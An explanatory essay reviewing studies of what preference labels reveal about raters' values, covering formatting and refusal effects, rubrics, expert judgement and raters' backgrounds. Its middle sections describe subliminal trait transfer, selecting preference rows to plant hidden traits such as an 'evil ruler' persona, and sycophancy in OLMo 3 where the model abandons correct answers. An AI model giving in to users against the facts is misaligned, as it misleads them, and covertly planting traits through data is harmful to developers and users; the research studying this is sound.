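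Inverse Constitutional AI tended to propose broad principles, such as addressing a request "with creativity and clarity". On LMArena, it missed the preferences for Markdown formatting and against refusals. But it did better in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, where it had eight significant features and the other method had four. The two methods also differ slightly in purpose, because Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't report what a dataset could have measured.

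### Refusals, formatting and agreement with the user

The strongest effect on LMArena was the 31-point penalty for refusing a request. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Developers often mix the two datasets, which trains the model on conflicting labels.

The conflict could come from the different settings, even if the two groups of people have the same values. Visitors to LMArena write their own requests and presumably want them fulfilled, while many of Anthropic's crowdworkers had the job of picking out harmful replies.

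Movva and colleagues found that LMArena visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, retrained a reward model, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard set of test questions for reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and instruction-following, didn't change significantly.

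This is good evidence that the method found labels that trained the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. It is weaker evidence of why visitors chose as they did. Some may want chatbots to produce harmful material, while others may have been testing the models or resented being lectured. Reversing the labels also replaces the visitors' judgement with the researchers'. That makes sense if the labels are evidence about what is safe, but not if visitors have the authority to decide.

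Formatting affected raters' preferences in several datasets. Markdown headings, lists and bold text gained 19 points on LMArena, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lost 48 points in Community Alignment. Individual raters in Community Alignment also differed more on formatting than on any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

Earlier studies had tested features that the researchers chose in advance. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) studied length, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters in Anthropic's data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) found a preference for detail by having language models describe the kind of person who would choose each answer. In BeaverTails, another safety dataset, "meticulous"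 was among the words typical of people who would choose the winning answers, and "concise" was among those for the losing answers.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied regression to a reward model's scores instead of to raters' choices. GPT-4 marked the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other features being equal. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. The amount eloquence added to the score fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

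These changes help show what the HH-RLHF labels added to the earlier training data. But the trained reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, so its scores don't fully reflect the raters' choices. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to ambiguous pairs. GPT-4 also tended to disagree with the human label in pairs the reward model got wrong both before and after training.

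### When a feature looks like a value

Some of the features Movva and colleagues found seem closer to values. In PRISM, answers that responded to a question about abortion with substantive information gained 11 points, and those with a neutral, formal tone gained 9. Answers that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points, and those that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with these subjects in a balanced way.

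But this preference concerns how a chatbot should behave, and it doesn't reveal which side of the abortion debate a participant is on.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, got advice on renting clothes or buying them second-hand. The loss therefore doesn't show that raters are indifferent to the environment, and 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

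A value that raters hold can appear with the wrong sign in a regression. Suppose that raters like sustainability a little, so mentioning it adds 0.2 to an answer's score, but that mentioning it also makes the answer less relevant, which subtracts 0.5. The answer then scores 0.3 lower and wins about 43% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. A regression that includes sustainability but not relevance would give sustainability a negative coefficient, as if raters disliked it.

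Adding relevance to the regression would help if researchers could measure it well, but they may always have left out another feature. Movva and colleagues state that their effects are correlations and that they can't be sure which features cause people to choose an answer. A reward model will learn the correlation whether or not the feature causes the choice, and might then penalise sustainability in answers about energy policy.

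The labels may still contain some information about values. The effect of the sustainability feature varied significantly with raters' politics and country, which would be hard to explain if raters simply found the feature irrelevant. But detecting this variation requires knowing who gave each label, and the usual three-entry row doesn't include that.

### What raters give as their reasons

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, looked for values in PRISM in a different way. They used a language model to classify the reasons in participants' written feedback on conversations that were supposed to be about values or controversial subjects. Participants could give several reasons. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency.

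If values often decide the choice between two answers, they should matter more when the answers express very different values. Yao and colleagues tested this using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition and self-direction. A language model estimated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers sorted the pairs into four equal groups by how much the two answers differed in these values.

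| Difference in values between the two answers | Feedback that mentions agreement with values |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 5.7% |
| Second quarter | 15.5% |
| Third quarter | 13.9% |
| Largest quarter | 10.4% |

Mentions of values rose after the first quarter and then fell. Yao and colleagues conclude that preferences reflect both agreement about values and other qualities of an answer, and that a preference label can't replace a statement of the rater's values.

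People may call an answer helpful because it fits their values. A rater who opposes abortion might find the balanced answer "more helpful" because it takes their objections seriously, and "more accurate" because they think the other answer is wrong. Few people would write that they preferred an answer because it matched their values. People's explanations of their choices are also unreliable, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed.

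The 11.4% is therefore better evidence about how people explain their choices than about how often values influence them. Even so, if "helpful" sometimes means "practical" and sometimes "in line with my values", neither the label nor the word identifies the value behind the choice.

Even a clearly stated opinion may not identify the value behind it. Yao and colleagues also surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who ranked the values relevant to a question and then wrote an answer. Two participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one in Singapore emphasised accurate, verifiable information and the one in China emphasised public safety and social order. Given a pair of answers to this question, they would probably choose the same one and so produce identical labels.

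Yao and colleagues recommend asking people directly which values matter most to them in a given situation. A language model judged that 95.3% of participants' answers were consistent with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values in each ranking, the figure fell to 84.5%. The order therefore carries some information, but most answers were compatible with both orders, so someone who had only the answer would often be unable to tell which value the participant had ranked first.

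Each person also may not have a single ranking to recover. Yao and colleagues used participants' answers to a standard questionnaire about their general values to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a specific situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average ranking also changed with the topic. Conformity ranked above self-direction on questions of law and justice, but well below it on personal life choices. Even a method that recovered rankings perfectly could therefore find only what a person prioritises on one kind of question.

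### One verdict for several qualities

A developer can also choose between values when turning detailed ratings into preference labels. UltraFeedback's labels, for instance, reduce GPT-4's scores for four qualities to a single preference. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) asks whether these labels represent general quality or a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The study re-scored 500 random pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety.

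The results fit that interpretation, but they would look similar if the labels had almost nothing to do with safety. The margin of error on the 45.2% is about four points either way, so the true figure could be just below 50%. Safety wasn't one of the four qualities that GPT-4 scored, and two answers to a harmless question may not differ in safety. A sharper test would use only pairs in which one answer is clearly more helpful and the other clearly safer. If the labels nearly always favoured the helpful answer, they would show a definite trade-off of safety for helpfulness. That trade-off would still reflect GPT-4's scoring and the way developers combined the scores, not the values of any human rater.

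### Traits that readers of the pairs can't see

A person reading the pairs could notice all of the features discussed so far, but several recent experiments have passed on traits that readers would be unlikely to find. These experiments build on a 2025 result called subliminal learning, in which a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Anthropic reported that this generally failed when the two models were built on different base models, which suggests that the lists contained patterns specific to a model.

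Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tried to do the same with preferences alone. A neutral model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. Another copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more probable this instruction made each list. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the neutral model on these pairs using direct preference optimization.

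They also trained a second model on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and asked both models about their favourite animal in 50 different ways. The first model gave the judge's favourite animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. The panda result is no better than chance.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a hidden channel that carries one bit per comparison. But the judge's preferences also determined which two of the five lists went into the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five lists, so each row could carry up to 4.3 bits.

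The effect also depended on access to the judge's internal probabilities. When the judge only stated which of two lists it preferred, as a human rater would, the model trained on its choices favoured the target animal less often than the model trained on the reversed labels. Results were mixed when the judge had been trained to prefer the animal.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, partly explain how such traits pass from judge to model. Their judges scored lists of made-up words or numbers, and the model that had written the lists learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. The judges favoured made-up words that shared letters with their animal's name. In lists of numbers, they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. A reader could check for these patterns, but only if they knew what to look for.

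Kim and Choi established transfer in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The effects were small. An effect of 0.035 on their scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which makes it doubtful that a human rater's love of cats could reach a model through choices between random numbers.

### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

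Ordinary preference data can also pass on hidden traits, as Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed by selecting certain rows. Suppose a developer wants a model to reply in Spanish but has a dataset with no Spanish in it. The method gives each row a score:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}$$

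Here $s$ is an instruction to reply in Spanish and $p$ is the probability that a model gives to an answer. The score is positive if the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The developer keeps the rows with the highest scores and trains a model on them without the instruction. The model then replies in Spanish. The method also worked for other traits, including an "evil ruler" persona. It also worked when the trained model came from a different family.

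Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this as the sum of many tiny correlations. Suppose each row points towards Spanish by 0.02 on average, with random variation of 1. A guess at the direction from one row would be right only 50.8% of the time. But over 25,000 independent rows, the total is 500, with random variation of about 158, so the direction is almost certain.

The experiment leaves the labels unchanged, and the trait comes from which rows are selected. A developer who filters preference data for some other reason could make a similar selection by accident. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such training amplifies tendencies the model already had rather than giving it new information. That would explain how a model could reply in Spanish after training on data that contained no Spanish.

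In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found an unplanned case of such transfer in the data used to train OLMo 3, an open language model. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

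About half of the preference data came from a rule that always ranked a large model's answer above a much smaller model's. The large model happened to give in to users far more often. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on these pairs, it gave in 35% of the time. The rate fell to 0.6% when they reversed the labels and left the text unchanged.

People reading the data would have struggled to predict this. Only 11 conversations in the dataset, or 0.004%, included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy that was visible in the answers raters chose. In OLMo 3's data, however, nobody had expressed a preference for sycophancy, so anyone who inferred the raters' values from the finished model's behaviour would have been wrong.

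A hidden trait may still be recoverable by other means. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for an instruction that would make a model's preferences match the labels. They first optimise a string of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then ask the model to put it into words, and keep the wording that fits the data best.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 pairs selected from a much larger preference dataset to make models either sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts recovered an instruction that revealed the trait. One began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". Random selections from the same dataset almost always gave generic instructions. This suggests that a trait readers miss can sometimes be recovered. But each selection had been made to instill a single, strong trait,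 and a dataset that reflects many people's values may have no such instruction to find.

### Separating values from everything else

These hidden-trait experiments used no labels from new human raters, and the studies of human labels couldn't separate values from other features of the answers. Separating values from quality in human labels would require new raters to compare answers in which the two vary independently.

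In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to rewrite Reddit comments so that they contained more or less of one attribute but otherwise kept the same meaning. The 19 attributes included humour, politeness and Schwartz's ten values. The researchers trained attribute detectors on the rewrites, then used the detectors to help a model predict which real comments got more votes. Those predictions can't show that a value caused a vote, because the real comments differed in many ways at once. Asking people to choose between the rewritten versions could show whether a value affects their choice.

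Two answers to a question about abortion might have the same facts, length and format, but one would give more weight to tradition and the other to self-direction. Other versions would make one of the two less practical, to see how much usefulness a rater will give up for an answer that fits their values. Independent readers would check that the rewriting changed only what was intended.

A few weeks before labeling, raters would rank the values that matter to them in the kinds of situations they will label, as Yao and colleagues' participants did. The researchers would then try to infer each rater's ranking from that rater's choices alone. The labels identify values if the inferred ranking matches the rater's own ranking better than the other raters' average ranking does. If the match disappears on new topics, the labels reveal priorities for a particular kind of question rather than general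 values. If it appears only when the researchers can group choices by rater, developers would have to start storing rater identifiers.

The same raters could also score each answer for helpfulness. If people who rank the answers in opposite orders also disagree about which is more helpful, even though both answers give the same practical advice, then "helpful" partly means "fits my values". Researchers could do a rough first test with the shared prompts and written reasons in Community Alignment.

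## Whether labels carry judgement that raters cannot put into words

The features that Movva and colleagues could describe captured, on average, about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model learned from the same labels. Some of the rest may be judgement that raters have but can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. Knowledge of this kind is called tacit knowledge. If preference labels contain it, a developer could train a model to meet a standard that nobody has managed to write down.

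In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It was unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, but they could recognise a good attempt, so they compared pairs of clips of the robot moving. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

The backflip is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it seems, because people can easily describe a backflip in words, and the difficulty was in turning that description into a formula. In another task, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was "standing upright". The resulting labels worked better than labels computed from the task's official reward, but the useful judgement was already in the instructions. Developers can now give a language model a written description, so the question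 for them is whether labels contain anything that a good description would leave out.

### From an unreported cue to a reward model

Labels can pass on tacit judgement only if raters use cues they can't report and the labels reflect those cues. The reward model must then learn the cues themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them.

Psychologists have good evidence that people use cues they can't report. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices with reasons that seem plausible, without observing their own thinking. They concede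 that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common conclusion that the study shows introspection is untrustworthy.

In this case the hidden cue was a bias unrelated to skill. Preference labels wouldn't preserve it if the answers appeared in random order, because a liking for the right-hand answer would become noise. Labels preserve a cue only if the paired answers differ on it. Researchers can test whether a cue affects raters' choices by changing only that feature of an answer and seeing whether the choices shift.

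Even perfect labels don't guarantee an accurate reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using labels that were computed from the game's real score and all collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

Researchers can tell whether a reward model has learned a cue or a correlate of it only from pairs in which the two favour different answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs, and in many of them the rejected answer is longer, better formatted or more confident than the preferred one. Three reward models that give each answer a single score picked the preferred answer 47% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is consistent with the models having learned to reward length and polish, although any reward model would do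 worse than usual on pairs chosen to be difficult.

### How much a checklist recovers

Another way to look for tacit judgement is to write a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, and check how often it favours the same answer as the raters. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can derive a preference from two answers' rubric scores, but can't tell from a preference which criteria each answer met.

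For the RubricBench pairs, human experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request without seeing the answers. An AI judge using these rubrics matched the preference labels 85% of the time, compared with 58% when it wrote its own. One user asked for code to convert SQL database queries to another format in "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to state that this was impossible, while the AI-written one checked for particular programming tools.

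So people could put most of the judgement behind these labels into words, even where AI models failed to. This may not be true for poems or moral advice, because reviewers removed subjective criteria from the rubrics, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checks may miss nuances in creative writing.

Written principles do worse on ordinary conversations. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models infer 30 principles from each of three datasets, including PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The principles predicted about 65% of new labels. The lists also had no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. Giving a language model the whole list and taking a majority vote among the same principles produced the same label for only 73% of pairs. Similarly, a rater might be able to name everything they care about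 but not explain how they weigh correctness against brevity.

The labels that principles fail to predict may be noise, so it helps to know how often raters agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. A model that learned to write rubrics from these labels reached 65.7% accuracy on new pairs. The researchers treat 71.4% as the practical limit on accuracy and attribute most of the remaining errors to ambiguous pairs.

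However, the limit could be higher. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual expert's choice 71% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, it would match it 83% of the time. Judgement that the experts share but the rubrics miss could therefore account for 6 to 17 percentage points of agreement.

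### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of rubrics and choices. It had 51 practising lawyers assess work on 30 legal tasks, with excellent, good and intermediate versions of each written by Claude Opus 4.6. A lawyer either chose between pairs of versions or scored each one using a rubric developed by legal experts. When choosing, lawyers picked the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time. Choosing took a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, and scoring took 4.7.

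Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. They also say their study can't separate this explanation from others, such as that comparing two texts is easier than scoring one.

Several details are evidence against tacit expertise as the reason choices did better than rubrics. The quality levels came from a written instruction that named six qualities, including analytical depth and precision, so somebody had already put the intended difference into words. The advantage of choices was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have the most tacit knowledge. All eight AI models that judged the same work also did better with choices.

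The better versions also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more judgements. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers' figure would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the figure for rubrics, which may also partly reflect length. But careful legal analysis often has to be long, so some of the association with length may reflect real quality.

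### Expert readers and everyone else

If labels contain skilled judgement, experts should choose differently from other people and agree more among themselves. Both are true of literary writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 experts trained in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Each pair they judged contained two imitations of the same well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. The reported odds ratios imply that the experts preferred the AI's passage for quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

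The experts agreed on quality with a kappa of 0.41, while the general readers' kappa was 0.08, barely above chance. Collecting more labels from general readers would therefore have made a developer more confident in the opposite verdict to the experts'. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier studies, in which literary experts favoured human writing and ordinary readers often preferred the AI's.

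Part of the experts' standard can be described. They tended to reject passages that AI-detection software flagged, and measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16% of this effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The software rarely flagged the new passages, and the experts now preferred the AI's passage for quality 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which counts majority votes, reports that the gap between the groups fell from 38.7 points to 6.7 after this training.

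The experts may have been judging quality, in which case the extra training made the writing better. Or they may have learned to spot machine-written prose and disliked it for that reason. Their agreement with one another doesn't show which explanation is right, because people from similar writing programmes could share a fashionable taste as easily as a skill at judging quality. The experts also wrote the human passages, although none of them judged their own.

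### Skill, noise or shared taste

A sceptic can therefore say that whatever a description leaves out is either noise, including the answers of raters with no stable opinion, or surface taste. Pure noise is easier to rule out because nobody can predict random errors. If a reward model predicts new labels better than any list of features does, it has learned some regularity in how people choose. But that regularity could be surface taste, such as a liking for a certain rhythm or a familiar phrase.

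Skilled judgement should repeat across skilled raters and also predict what happens later. Suppose a rubric puts research proposal A ahead of proposal B, but eight out of ten researchers choose B. If ten other researchers mostly choose B as well, the choice probably isn't noise. If B then leads to the better result, and this happens across many such pairs, the researchers knew something that the rubric left out. A regression can express the same test:

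$$\log \frac{P(\text{A turns out better})}{P(\text{B turns out better})} = a\,c + b\,e$$

Here $c$ is A's lead on the rubric, and $e$ is the share of experts who chose A minus the share who chose B. If $b$ is above zero, the experts' choices help predict the outcome even when the rubric score is known. The rubric would need to include length and formatting, because otherwise $b$ could include their effects.

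*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied whether researchers share such judgements. Ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did little to raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels, but agreement reached 68% for revised judgements made with strong confidence.

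Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time, though the estimate often combines scores from two people who each rated only one of the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%. Experienced researchers therefore share some judgement about proposals, at least when they are confident and the difference seems large to them.

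The best AI model in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The 17-point gap doesn't measure tacit judgement, because the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and part of the gap has a cause that is easy to describe. The instructions told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models were given the same instructions but focused on this anyway. On pairs of proposals written for different questions, where this matters less, Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 69% of the time.

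The researchers could also explain many of their disagreements once they talked. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work. Another 21% came from giving different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality, and 17% from one person misreading the text. If the labels contained judgement beyond the written instructions, showing the models examples of researchers' choices should have helped. This helped only some models, and the models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

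None of this shows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have worked. *TastyBench* uses a later outcome, the rate at which other papers cite a piece of research, but its creators suspect citations are a flawed measure. *TasteVal* (2026) scores people and AI models by the results of the experiments they choose. At least two experts attempt each task, with the same limits on time and computing power and the same AI model writing the code, and the best human attempt is the standard for comparison. A model that predicts experts' preferences poorly could still score well on this kind of test if the experiments it chose worked.

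To test the TASTE labels against outcomes, someone would have to carry out both the preferred and the rejected proposal in each pair. The 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals, modelled on projects meant to take one or two people four months. Completing them all would take human researchers at least 200 person-months.

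## How a rater's background changes the labels

Trained writers and general readers often preferred different passages, so a label can depend on who gives it. Raters also differ in country, age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education. Early evidence that these differences affect labels came from ratings of offensive language. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recount in *DICES Dataset* (2023) that raters who were African American or LGBTQ rated toxicity significantly differently from raters who were neither. It is less obvious that background should affect a choice between two recipes or two draft emails.

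### Telling a group difference from chance

If two groups of raters judge different conversations, a gap between their labels may come from the conversations rather than the raters. Aroyo and colleagues avoided this problem by having every rater judge the same 350 conversations, in each of which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the conversations for safety and dropped 19 of them for poor work, leaving 104.

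A gap between groups can still arise by chance when each group has few people. The 104 raters included 21 Asian and 25 White people, who together gave about 16,000 overall ratings. If raters called 30% of conversations unsafe on average and all the ratings were independent, chance would typically move the gap between these two groups by about 0.7 percentage points. But some raters are stricter than others. If their personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, chance typically moves the gap by 4.4 points, so even an eight-point gap could be due to chance.

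Researchers therefore use models that allow for differences between individual raters and between items:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{g(i)} + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, $\beta_0$ is the overall level, $u_i$ is the rater's personal strictness, $v_j$ is how harmful the item seems to raters in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The group effect $\beta_{g(i)}$ counts as real only if adding it improves the fit of a model that already includes the other terms.

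Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted such models to eight datasets of ratings for safety, offensiveness and similar qualities. Adding raters' demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) significantly improved the fit in six of the eight. So did adding their cultural zone, a group of countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey. Cultural zone still improved the fit in six datasets after the models accounted for demographics.

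These effects are real but small. On average, demographics accounted for 5.25% of the variation in strictness between raters, and cultural zone for 5.08%. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points, accounting for 5% of the variance reduces it only to 9.7. Knowing a rater's age, gender and ethnicity therefore barely helps predict how strict they are.

The 5% measures only whether a group is stricter or more lenient overall. A group that is stricter about religion and more lenient about sex could have an effect of zero. To find differences on particular items, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their people lean traditional or secular and whether they value security or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. About 10% of items qualified in most datasets,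 and about 3% under a stricter threshold.

Some of those items would qualify by chance. Take two quadrants with three raters each, the minimum that Saakyan and colleagues allowed, and suppose each rater has a 50% chance of calling the item unsafe. Their formula would label the item culturally sensitive 22% of the time, even though the groups don't differ. Most items had more raters, but extra raters don't solve the problem for items that divide every group evenly. Shuffling raters between quadrants and counting again would show how much of the 10% is due to chance.

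The results for DICES-990, a larger companion dataset with raters in India and the United States, are harder to attribute to chance. Of its 130 culturally sensitive items, 107 were judged unsafe only by the Indian raters and 23 only by the American raters. If the two groups were equally strict, these numbers would be roughly equal.

Dividing raters into finer groups soon leaves too few people in each group to estimate its effect on the ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses DICES ratings with a similar model that includes combinations of traits. For Latine raters who were also in a category labelled "other", the estimated effect was −0.02, with a plausible range from −3.8 to 3.1, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction or with none.

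### Values, local knowledge and the prompts people write

Background can affect labels because people want different things. One comment in Saakyan and colleagues' data called something "disgusting" and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Different attitudes to religion are the natural explanation. If background made no difference, the chance that the five raters who objected would be exactly the five from traditional countries would be 1 in 1,287. But the dataset has over 4,000 items, so a few such splits could occur by chance.

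Raters who share values can also know different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used a survey in five countries and left some questions out of the translated versions, including "How do I get a good score on the SAT?" Many people in Italy can't tell good advice about this American university entrance test from bad. Similarly, an American might not notice that an Area Agency on Aging is no help to someone in Geneva. Aroyo and colleagues began their questionnaire by asking whether the topic of the conversation was familiar, which helps identify labels affected by missing knowledge.

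The distinction matters because a developer can give raters knowledge they lack. A rater who learns that the agency doesn't exist in Switzerland will probably change the label, whereas a Catholic who learns more about a critic's reasons may still find the comment offensive.

Background also affects labels when raters write their own prompts. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. After they controlled for conversation type, 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often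 than Americans.

These differences could make people with identical tastes appear to disagree. Suppose everyone prefers model X to model Y 40% of the time on questions about abortion and 60% of the time on questions about cooking. A group that asks about the two topics equally often will prefer X 50% of the time. A group that asks about abortion only 10% of the time and cooking the rest will prefer X 58% of the time.

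### Which models people in PRISM preferred

Kirk and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing models using only participants who had held equal numbers of unguided conversations, conversations about their values and ones about controversial subjects. This left 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations. The ranking of the 21 models still varied by region. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants in Africa, a Llama model of the same size fell seven in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States.

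Such shifts are weak evidence of cultural taste. Participants still chose their own topics within each type of conversation, and the topic also affected the ranking. The model Zephyr did very well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Chance also has a large effect. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models finished with fairly similar scores, so a small change in ratings could move a model several places.

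In some cases, different people asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same, but 14 people are too few to establish how much of the difference was due to religion. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of PRISM's safety ratings, demographics account for 2.7% of the variation between raters and cultural zone accounts for 1.4%. Even these figures may include the effect of topic, because only one person rated each conversation.

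### Everyday prompts in five countries

The survey that preceded the Community Alignment dataset showed the same answers to people in different countries, so that differences in topic would not affect the comparison. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose the best of four short answers. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, such as traditional to secular, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

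The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 according to the answer's position on the scale, then averaged each person's scores. The distributions were similar in all five countries, and scores varied widely within each. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts weren't political. The value scales come from the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride. People's attitudes to these may have little to do with which wedding toast they prefer.

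This is the best evidence that nationality matters little on ordinary prompts, but the scoring may have hidden some differences. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The comparison therefore omitted the largest visible difference between countries. That difference may reflect values, since the ordinary answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive. It may also reflect translation quality or less careful answering, since someone choosing at random would pick the ordinary answer only 25% of the time.

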